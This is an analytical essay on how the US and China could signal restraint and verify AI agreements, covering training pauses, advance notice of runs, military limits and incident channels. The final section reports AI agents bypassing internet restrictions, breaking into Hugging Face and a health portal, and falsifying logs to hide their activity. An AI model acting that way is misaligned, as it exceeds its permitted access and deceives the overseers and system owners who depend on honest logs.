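Fearon's two kinds of signal differ in when the state takes a loss and in whether that loss depends on its later conduct. Quek (2020) noted in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* that these features can combine in four ways. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner (2023) applied all four combinations to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, a policy brief for CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. The examples below come from that brief, and the discussion of weaknesses draws on Patell and Guest.

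| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Example in AI | Weakness as a sign of restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now, whatever it does later | Large investments in facilities for testing models | A dominance-seeking state would also pay to avoid an attack. |
| Installment | Later, whatever it does | Accounting for the use of chips in data centers | A dominance-seeking state would pay this too. |
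| Tied hands | Later, if it breaks its word | Public commitments to test models | Voters may not punish a broken promise to a rival. |
| Reducible | Now, but it can recover some of the cost later | Investment in models that people can interpret | The gains from dominance may be larger than the cost. |

Chip accounting is more useful than the table suggests because it can also expose a violation. In the pause example, it would help by raising the chance of detection, even if it cost almost nothing.

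In Quek's experiments, all four kinds of cost made a signal more credible when the cost was high, but only reducible costs did so when it was low. For restraint, Patell and Guest suggest a deposit that a state would forfeit if it used AI to threaten another state's survival. The deposit would have to outweigh what the state could gain by breaking its word. But a penalty that restrains a state today may mean little to it after AI has made it much stronger, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. A trillion dollars is about 3 percent of a $30 trillion economy, but it would be only 0.3 percent if AI made that economy ten times larger. The state's intentions may also change, through an election or because power makes its leaders more ambitious.

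The evidence on tied hands is mixed. Yoder cites experiments in which voters punished broken assurances less than broken threats, or not at all, while Patell and Guest cite a survey experiment which found that punishment by voters could make assurances credible. A promise to slow AI down may be a special case. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) quotes an October 2026 poll in which 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. These voters might punish a president who broke a promise to slow down, though not for China's sake. They would have less reason to punish one who slowed down as promised and later used an AI lead against China.

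Patell and Guest also consider ways for a state to remove its option to dominate. American developers could build systems that refuse to help with a bid for dominance, even if the US government asks. A more modest step would be to add respect for other countries' sovereignty to the documents that set out how a model should behave. But developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably, and anyone with the weights can easily undo the training. A model that refuses to design a weapon might still do research that leads to one, or help build a successor that does not refuse. China would also have to be sure that the United States had no secret system without these limits.

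Partial reassurance may be enough to prevent a war. Suppose Chinese leaders would attack only if they saw more than a 20 percent chance that the United States would use AI to end their country's independence. They see a 50 percent chance that AI can provide a decisive advantage, a 60 percent chance that the United States would get it, and an 80 percent chance that it would use it against them. Multiplied together, these give a 24 percent chance, which is enough for China to attack. If American signals lower the last figure to 60 percent, the total falls to 18 percent and China does not attack, although its leaders still think the United States would probably use a decisive advantage against them.

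### American acts of 2026

American companies and officials made many statements about restraint in 2026, mostly for domestic audiences. A Chinese analyst could still judge each one by who gave something up for it, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether Beijing could verify it.

| Act | Who paid | Reversible? | Could Beijing check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training pauses | OpenAI, in lost time and a delayed product | Yes | Only that the product did not appear |
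| Anthropic's training delay | Anthropic, in lost time against competitors | Yes, when Anthropic is satisfied | Only through Anthropic's own documents |
| Anthropic's dropped pledge to pause | Perhaps Anthropic, in reputation | Yes | Yes, because the policy is public |
| Amodei's call for a slowdown with chip controls | American companies, if they slowed; Chinese companies, through the controls | Yes | The controls, but not the slowdown |
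| Embedded evaluators | Companies, in staff time and secrecy | Yes, unless a law requires them | Only what the evaluators publish |
| White House Accord | The companies that signed, very little | Yes | No |
| Trump's refusal to slow down | Nobody immediately | Yes | Yes, if companies keep building |

OpenAI's pauses are good evidence that the company feared losing control of its agents, but they provide almost no evidence about American aims toward China. The pauses did interrupt its work. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company stopped part of its training for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28. In September, the Press Trust of India reported, OpenAI announced a wider pause after an agent bypassed its internet restrictions. But a state that wanted dominance would also stop a system it could not control. Yoder makes the general point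 that an observer often cannot tell which issue motivated a cooperative act.

On November 30, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. The delay was not a response to an incident. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) adds that dozens of engineers had moved from capability work to teams such as safety and security, and that more than 100 other employees were following. Smaller research projects continued.

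*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei calls six weeks very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He puts their lead over Chinese models at no more than six to 12 months in most cases. If every American company had paused for six weeks, the country would have given up between 12 and 23 percent of such a lead, but only Anthropic paused. If Anthropic was a month ahead of its nearest American competitor, its delay would put that competitor in front and set the country back by a month at most. A pause can therefore do much more harm to a company's competitive position than to its country's.

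Outsiders also have trouble confirming the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the new one. It also found the best evidence that the delay was real, which is that Anthropic had mentioned it on October 26 in the filing for its stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. In Fearon's terms, the filing tied Anthropic's hands more tightly than the essay did. The company's shares rose about 7 percent on the morning of the announcement, but this does not show that investors thought the delay would cost the company nothing, because index funds had to buy the stock that day.

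Some of Anthropic's precautions could even alarm a rival. The company now trains sensitive models on isolated clusters to make their weights harder to steal, but a Chinese analyst watching for a bid for dominance might count such a cluster as a site hardened against attack. Its decision to hold back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 could also cause alarm. Amodei later wrote that the company probably lost much of its lead of several months by waiting. Beijing could see that the model was not on general sale, but a company preparing a bid for dominance might also withhold its best model.

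Anthropic has also promised not to use a new frontier model for capability research during the first 14 days after training it. Of these acts, only this one is aimed directly at automated AI research. But the company can continue the work with older models, and safety research is exempt, so the rule depends on a distinction between safety and capability research that outsiders can seldom check.

Anthropic's record also makes promises like this harder to believe. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that in February 2026 the company dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy may be a more honest account of what the company would do under pressure, but the change also shows foreign governments that a company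 can release itself from a commitment by rewriting a document.

Amodei's call for a slowdown reached Beijing together with his support for chip controls. That combination is poorly suited to persuading China to slow down, because a threat works only if the target expects to be spared when it complies. According to *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don’t*, even severe and believable threats can fail without that assurance. Amodei did not offer to end the controls if China slowed down, and he wrote in the second essay that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Eleven days before that essay appeared, the US Commerce Department began requiring licenses for overseas data centers that rent large amounts of advanced American computing power to Chinese companies, according to a Reuters report relayed by Fraza.

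Evaluators embedded in AI companies could verify declared restraint better than outsiders, because they would see what outsiders cannot. Amodei wants federal law to require them and to give them the same access as employees. This may work well as a domestic safeguard, but Beijing has no reason to trust evaluators who answer to American companies or officials and whose reports the company may redact. If the evaluators published their findings in full, or if China could help choose them, this would reassure Beijing more but would also expose more secrets.

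The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology companies signed in September 2026, is voluntary and close to cheap talk. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, note that it commits companies to find and fix security problems but does not require them to tell regulators and sets no deadlines. The main federal agency that tests AI has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner recommend sunk costs such as large spending on testing, which the United States has not made.

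Trump's position has changed more than once. In May 2026 he abandoned an order that would have let companies submit models for government testing up to 90 days before release. He told reporters he did not want to get in the way of the American lead over China, according to Fortune (2026). Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) recounts that he then issued a weaker order on June 2, with a voluntary 30-day period. In September, CBS News reported him saying that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes".

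That refusal is also only a statement, and a state may exaggerate its resolve to get better terms. But Yoder argues that states can usually signal resolve more easily than good intentions, because a state that means what it says loses nothing extra by committing itself. Beijing may therefore believe Trump's refusal more readily than a company's declared restraint, especially while data centers continue to grow. The refusal does not prove he wants dominance, since a president afraid of falling behind would say the same.

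### Chinese declarations

Chinese declarations are no more convincing by these standards. Brookings points out that the 2024 understanding on keeping AI out of nuclear command was a mutual declaration, not a formal agreement. China gave up little by making it, since few leaders would want a machine to decide on nuclear war. Washington also cannot inspect China's nuclear command system to check that China is complying.

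In July 2026 China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with 29 founding members, including Russia and Pakistan. Running an international body takes money and effort, but it can also give the founder influence. Yoder explains that supporting an institution reassures a rival when the institution serves the order the rival prefers. Some observers saw the new organization as an answer to Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains, so Washington has little reason to be reassured by it.

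China's domestic rules are a better signal. Lee and Hedlin report that its internet regulator now requires safety tests, traceable models and protection against loss of control. Chinese companies bear the cost, and foreigners can read the rules, though they cannot easily see how strictly officials apply them. Beijing could also exempt a secret program. Even a state seeking dominance has a reason to adopt such rules, because they protect its own government from AI it cannot control.

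Other statements set conditions for the United States, as each government waits for the other to accept limits first. Before the September summit, the Associated Press quoted a social media account linked to Chinese state media as saying that substantive talks could begin only after Washington proved that safety rules bound American companies.

### Leader and follower

A pause by a leading state can mean something different from the same pause by a state that is behind. Yoder argues that rising states have particular difficulty reassuring others, because they have a reason to cooperate while they are weak and may lose it once they are strong. In the early 2000s China mostly cooperated with American-led institutions, but some American observers doubted that this would last, since even a China with hostile aims would have wanted to avoid opposition while it grew.

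It is unclear which country is the rising power in the AI competition. China has gained on the United States economically for decades, but automated research could widen the American lead in AI. A Chinese official may therefore doubt American restraint because it might end once the balance of power shifts further in America's favor. American officials once doubted China's restraint for the same reason, and may still.

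A follower may also slow down only because it lacks compute, as Daniel Remler suspects of China. Reuters reported in November that the Chinese company Z.AI might have to delay its next flagship model from late 2026 to early 2027 or later because of the new American rules. Another company, Moonshot AI, expected the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all access to foreign data centers.

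The country that leads in AI has more to give up by slowing down, but perhaps less than it appears. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not learn from American models and methods. If American labs held back new models for six months, Chinese labs would lose roughly six months of material to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. ChinaTalk treats this as a reason to slow down without waiting for China. It also makes a slowdown a less persuasive signal, because an American government that wanted dominance might slow down too without losing much of its lead.

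Being behind can help in negotiations. The Los Angeles Times describes a pattern in which Beijing obtains easier terms by saying it is less developed than the United States, as when it joined the World Trade Organization. China can also argue that if only Americans are trying to build AGI, they are the ones who should stop. Even a Chinese government that wanted only security would have reason to say this, so the argument is weak evidence of Beijing's aims.

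### David Sacks's objection

David Sacks argued that the United States could check Soviet commitments during the Cold War but that nobody could verify a Chinese promise to slow down. He concluded that a slowdown would "hand the whole ball game to China". In June, he had said that the American lead was only six to nine months and that every month counted, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*.

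The Cold War comparison overstates how well the superpowers could verify each other's restraint. They could count missile silos, but their talks on anti-satellite weapons failed largely because neither could verify a ban. If Washington cannot check a Chinese pause, as Sacks objects, Beijing cannot check an American one either, so its refusal to trust American promises does not prove bad faith.

Several proposals dispute that verification is impossible. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China limit the size of training runs and track AI chips to check compliance. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) examines how states could verify compliance with several possible agreements. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*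 (2026) contends that no futuristic technology is necessary, because the US and Chinese governments could give auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies.

Sacks has a stronger case about purpose than about activity, since auditors could find a large training run more easily than they could discover what a state meant to do with the result. The auditors' proposal also has the problem Coe and Vaynman identified, because people with that much access would learn far more than whether a company had paused. But the pause example suggests that verification need not be perfect. With those numbers, a 40 percent chance of catching a cheat would be enough, though the required chance rises with the value of being believed. If being believed were worth 60 to a dominance-seeking state, inspectors would need a 90 percent chance.

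Samm Sacks, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told the Associated Press that a formal agreement might be nearly impossible, but that Trump and Xi needed only to create political room by acknowledging that AI endangers both countries. Either leader could say this whatever he intended, but it could still be useful because the two do not have to trust each other to recognize a shared danger.

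The importance of David Sacks's objection depends partly on how long the slowdown lasts. If ChinaTalk's estimates are right, the United States could slow down for some months without any Chinese promise and probably keep its lead. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, thinks that making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to "signal seriousness to China", and then negotiate. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he would want the United States to resume as slowly as it could without losing. The option to resume makes pausing less risky for the United States, but it also makes the pause easier for a government with hostile aims to imitate.

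## Agreements that do not depend on knowing a program's purpose

The United States and China could agree on some rules for AI without settling what either country's research is for. They could give advance notice of large training runs, limit what AI systems may do, keep military AI separate from civilian AI, or report accidents to each other. The table compares these four forms of agreement, and its last column is a judgment about who has the most to lose.

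| Form | What someone must observe | What inspection gives away | Who is likely to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | Large training runs, before they finish | Experiment schedules and spare computing capacity | A state that expects its lead to become permanent |
| Limits on conduct | The forbidden act | Little if the victim can see the act, a great deal if it happens inside a command system | Armed forces and spies who want to keep the option |
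| Separation | Marked military systems, and the absence of unmarked ones | Where the armed forces use AI, and company secrets | Armies that rely on commercial models, and states left out of the arrangement |
| Incident channels | Accidents, usually in the systems of the company that caused them | Software flaws and unreleased capabilities | Companies that fear blame, and agencies with operations to hide |

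### Advance notice of large training runs

Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, gave a detailed example of the first form in August 2026. In it, the United States and China must declare any training run above a set amount of compute before it starts. National laws require laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters to keep records that would show any tampering. A jointly run technical office compares those records with chip inventories and asks for access to a site when they don't match. The two governments agree beforehand on what counts as a serious breach and on the consequences, such as stricter inspections or lost access to each other's markets.

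This agreement would give each country a warning but would not stop either from building anything, so its value depends on how early the warning comes. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second and running at 40 percent utilization, needs about 29 days to reach 10^26 operations. If the technical office reads the records once a week, it can spot an undeclared run about three weeks before it finishes. A cluster ten times as large finishes in about three days, and the office may learn of the run only after someone has copied the model.

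In her chapter for the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps says she thinks the greatest danger is a long period before AGI when states are unsure what their rivals can do, so a faster, more transparent race might be safer. Miles Brundage argues in the same collection that speed is dangerous because it leads developers to neglect safety. Advance notice would provide some of the transparency Kreps wants without speeding up the race.

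Daley's proposal is conditional on neither side expecting a small lead to become a lasting monopoly. Suppose a state saves 12 in emergency spending when it receives notice of a rival's breakthrough, and the state that makes the breakthrough loses 2 by giving it. A leading state that expects to make 80 percent of the breakthroughs still expects to gain 0.8 from mutual notice (0.2 × 12 − 0.8 × 2). But if the breakthrough would bring a permanent monopoly, and notice shifts 50 from the winner to the loser, the leader expects to lose 30 and the follower to gain 30. The leader will then refuse the follower's request for notice.

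Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump's belief that the United States is ahead makes it easier for him to approve talks with China, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. But the same belief would make him less willing to reveal training runs if he also thought the lead could become permanent.

### Better monitoring is also better spying

The software that detects a hidden training run can also extract secrets from the data a laboratory hands over to prove its honesty. Daley argues that a stronger monitor can therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

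Suppose a laboratory will accept monitoring only if its rival can reconstruct less than 30 percent of its experiment schedule, and the rival insists on at least a 40 percent chance of catching a hidden run. With today's software, monthly reports give the rival a 40 percent chance of detection and reveal 25 percent of the schedule, so both can accept them. Better software raises the chance of detection to 60 percent but also reveals 50 percent of the schedule. The laboratory then agrees only to quarterly reports, which reveal 28 percent of the schedule and give the rival a 35 percent chance of detection. That is too low for the rival, so the agreement fails even though the software has improved.

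Daley wants engineers to separate the proof of compliance from everything else in the inspection data, and to let the inspected country check what the inspectors collected and kept. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of this other information in six narrow verification tasks. Daley concedes that nobody knows whether their methods would work against a government determined to defeat them, and no safeguard could control what intelligence services infer from other sources.

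### Three inspections or seven

Better technology also cannot settle how much verification is enough. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to enforce a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. Inspectors could resolve the doubt, but they might also spy. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and that neither came from a technical expert. The treaty that the two countries signed that year left out underground tests, the ones that required intrusive inspection.

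Suppose seismograph readings could not identify ten suspicious events a year, and inspectors chose at random which of them to inspect. If one was a secret test, three inspections would have a 30 percent chance of finding it, and seven would have a 70 percent chance. If three were secret tests, three inspections would have a 71 percent chance of finding at least one, and seven would have a 99 percent chance. Three inspections might therefore satisfy a government that worried about a series of tests but not one that worried about a single test, and these probabilities cannot settle which government is right.

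The number of inspections, the inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty were all obstacles to agreement between the two sides. A country could also muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, which gave opponents of a ban another reason for doubt. They emphasized the assumptions that made this look easy, while supporters emphasized how hard it would be to dig the cavity unnoticed.

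Daley expects the same quarrel over AI. Governments would have to decide how large a hidden run monitors must be able to catch, how quickly, and how to count a run that several companies share. If the threshold is 10^26 operations, four companies that each contribute 3 × 10^25 would together exceed it, though none would alone. Opponents of an agreement could cite any such gap as proof that nobody can verify the agreement. Demands for certainty lead to demands for more access, which increases the fear of spying. Governments then share less data, leaving more uncertainty for opponents to cite.

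No agreement of this kind exists for AI, so Daley's account of this cycle is still a forecast based on the history of arms control. He suggests that scientists from both countries begin testing monitoring methods together before their governments take firm positions. There is an encouraging but slow precedent in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, whose verification system includes methods that an international group of scientists had spent two decades developing and testing.

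### Limits on conduct

Governments can also restrict how capabilities are used without restricting the capabilities themselves. The American and Chinese armed forces already have rules of behavior for encounters between their ships and aircraft. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* reported that officers from both countries met in November 2026 to review how they had carried out the rules that year. A captain can see that another country's destroyer has come dangerously close without knowing why that country built it.

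Agreements that do not depend on knowing a program's purpose are easiest to verify when the victim of a violation can see it. Most limits on military AI lack this advantage. For example, the 2024 understanding between Presidents Biden and Xi on human control of nuclear weapons covers systems that neither country would let the other inspect.

By the American account, Trump and Xi extended the idea when they met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that both sides had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Chinese foreign ministry's more cautious account mentioned keeping AI under human control but no specific military limits, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat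 algoritmus* noted.

The two accounts allow very different practices. If an AI system proposes 200 targets in ten minutes, a human is involved whether an officer approves each target, with three seconds for each, or approves the whole operation in a single decision. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported on November 28 that neither government had explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it.

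A rule against sending AI agents into the other country's hospitals or power grids would be easier to verify, because the victims could find the agents in their own networks and inspectors would not need to visit the country that sent them. To prove its accusation, the victim might still have to reveal how it detected the intrusion. Intelligence services in both countries would probably resist a rule that put useful targets off limits. A state could also obey the rule for years while building the capability to break it.

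### An "AI cartel"

Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the dead zone, where states need close inspection but cannot safely allow it. To move military AI out of that zone, their chapter for Kreps and colleagues proposes an "AI cartel", a group of leading states and companies that would enforce common standards to make military systems look different from civilian ones. The standards could cover hardware, watermarks and safety protocols.

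The proposal relies on commercial interest more than on trust. Companies that joined could charge governments more, keep their access to valuable markets and use public money to meet the standards. If a company had to spend $200 million to build a separate military version of a model, but would lose $1 billion in sales if the cartel shut it out, it would join whether or not it cared about international stability. A Chinese company that already cannot sell to the American government would lose much less by being shut out.

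Inspectors could easily check marked systems, but they would also have to search the civilian systems for unmarked military ones. If an army hides ten unmarked systems among 10,000 civilian systems, inspectors who examine 500 at random have only about a 40 percent chance of finding any of them. Those 500 examinations would also expose commercial secrets, which the cartel is meant to avoid. Honest marking would also show an enemy where the armed forces depend on AI.

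Armed forces have their own reasons to refuse. Commercial companies build most of the best models, and an army that has to use separate hardware may get them later and pay more. A cartel also fits poorly with China's stated position. In September 2026 a foreign ministry spokesman said that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Beijing might still join a small club that treated it as an equal, but it would struggle to defend the club to the countries left out.

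The collection's editors say the proposal turns a technical problem into a political one, though it would still not reveal what a country's research was for.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials have made the most progress on a channel for reporting incidents, the least demanding kind of agreement. The Los Angeles Times traces the idea to a 2023 meeting in Woodside, California, where Xi and his foreign minister appeared serious about an emergency line for AI. The Geneva talks of 2024 went badly, but the statement on nuclear weapons followed that November. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the talks but found it uninterested. The administration became interested in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials in both capitals.

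China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that US and Chinese trade negotiators discussed AI during their economic talks in September 2026. Trump and Xi then agreed at their Washington summit to set up a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) pointed out that they had not made clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other.

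The Chinese and US governments planned another round of AI talks for November. Yuyuan Tantian, an account with links to Chinese state media, wrote in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that Chinese negotiators hoped to discuss a shared definition of major risk, rules for reporting incidents, and a larger role for other countries. The rules would cover which events to report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens to a government that fails to report.

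Progress was slow. Shortly before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent still spoke of the direct channel as something to establish, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. The leaders reached the understanding on military decisions when they met on November 19, but that meeting does not seem to have been the planned round of the dialogue, because five days later Caixin still described the dialogue as due in November. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that both governments had confirmed November 27 as the date. It is unclear whether the delegations met that day and, if so, what they agreed.

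According to VOA, former National Security Council official Chris McGuire told a panel that the September results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow.

### When an accident looks like an attack

AI agents have already broken into systems that nobody told them to enter. VOA, citing Reuters, reports that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise in 2026 and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

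Suppose the same agents had entered a Chinese hospital network. Investigators would have found hundreds of coordinated intruders, forged records and a trail leading to an American company, much as they would have if an American intelligence agency had ordered the operation. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, doubts that either government has a way to assure the other in such a case that no deliberate attack is under way. A government that already expects sabotage of its AI projects would be especially likely to assume the attack was deliberate.

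The company responsible may not know what has happened either. The attack on Hugging Face took place on July 11–13, and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. According to OpenAI's technical report, published in August 2026, OpenAI found only on July 20 that its own agents had probably carried it out. In a similar case, an American official calling Beijing could honestly deny knowing about the intrusion for several days, and the denial would look like a lie a week later.

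A prompt notice can change how a rival interprets an intrusion. Suppose Chinese officials believe that 20 out of 100 intrusions by American agents are deliberate and 80 are accidents. The United States promptly reports 56 of the accidents and falsely reports six of the deliberate attacks as accidents. An intrusion reported this way has about a 10 percent chance of being deliberate, compared with 37 percent (14 of 38) for one that isn't reported. Once a channel for notices exists, an unreported intrusion therefore looks more suspicious than it did before, even if the company failed to detect its own accident.

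Speed therefore depends on what happens inside each country. The consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents, then an agreed threshold for telling the other side, and probably technical staff to run the channel. The White House Accord does not require companies to report such incidents.

A hostile state could also use the channel to pass off an attack as an accident. If the United States were as likely to send an accident notice for a deliberate attack as for a real accident, the notice would leave China's estimate at 20 percent. A notice is more convincing when it includes the information needed to shut the agents out, because a state carrying out a deliberate attack would lose its access by sending that information. But the information could also expose the software flaw that the agents exploited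 or the abilities of an unreleased model, and Triolo thinks the channel will last only if both sides can protect what they share.

Incident reports may still be the easiest of the four forms for China to accept. At a forum in Hong Kong around the start of December, Chinese experts rejected American calls to slow AI down. Gao Wen, a member of China's national AI advisory committee, said development mattered more than anything else. But Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, proposed treating AI like civil aviation, with safety standards and mandatory incident reports, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*.

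The governments would still have to agree on the threshold. Kyle Chan told VOA that he expected them to focus on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. This focus would keep the number of notices manageable, but it might exclude cases in which an agent enters a government health portal and damages nothing, even though investigators could easily mistake such an intrusion for the first stage of an attack.
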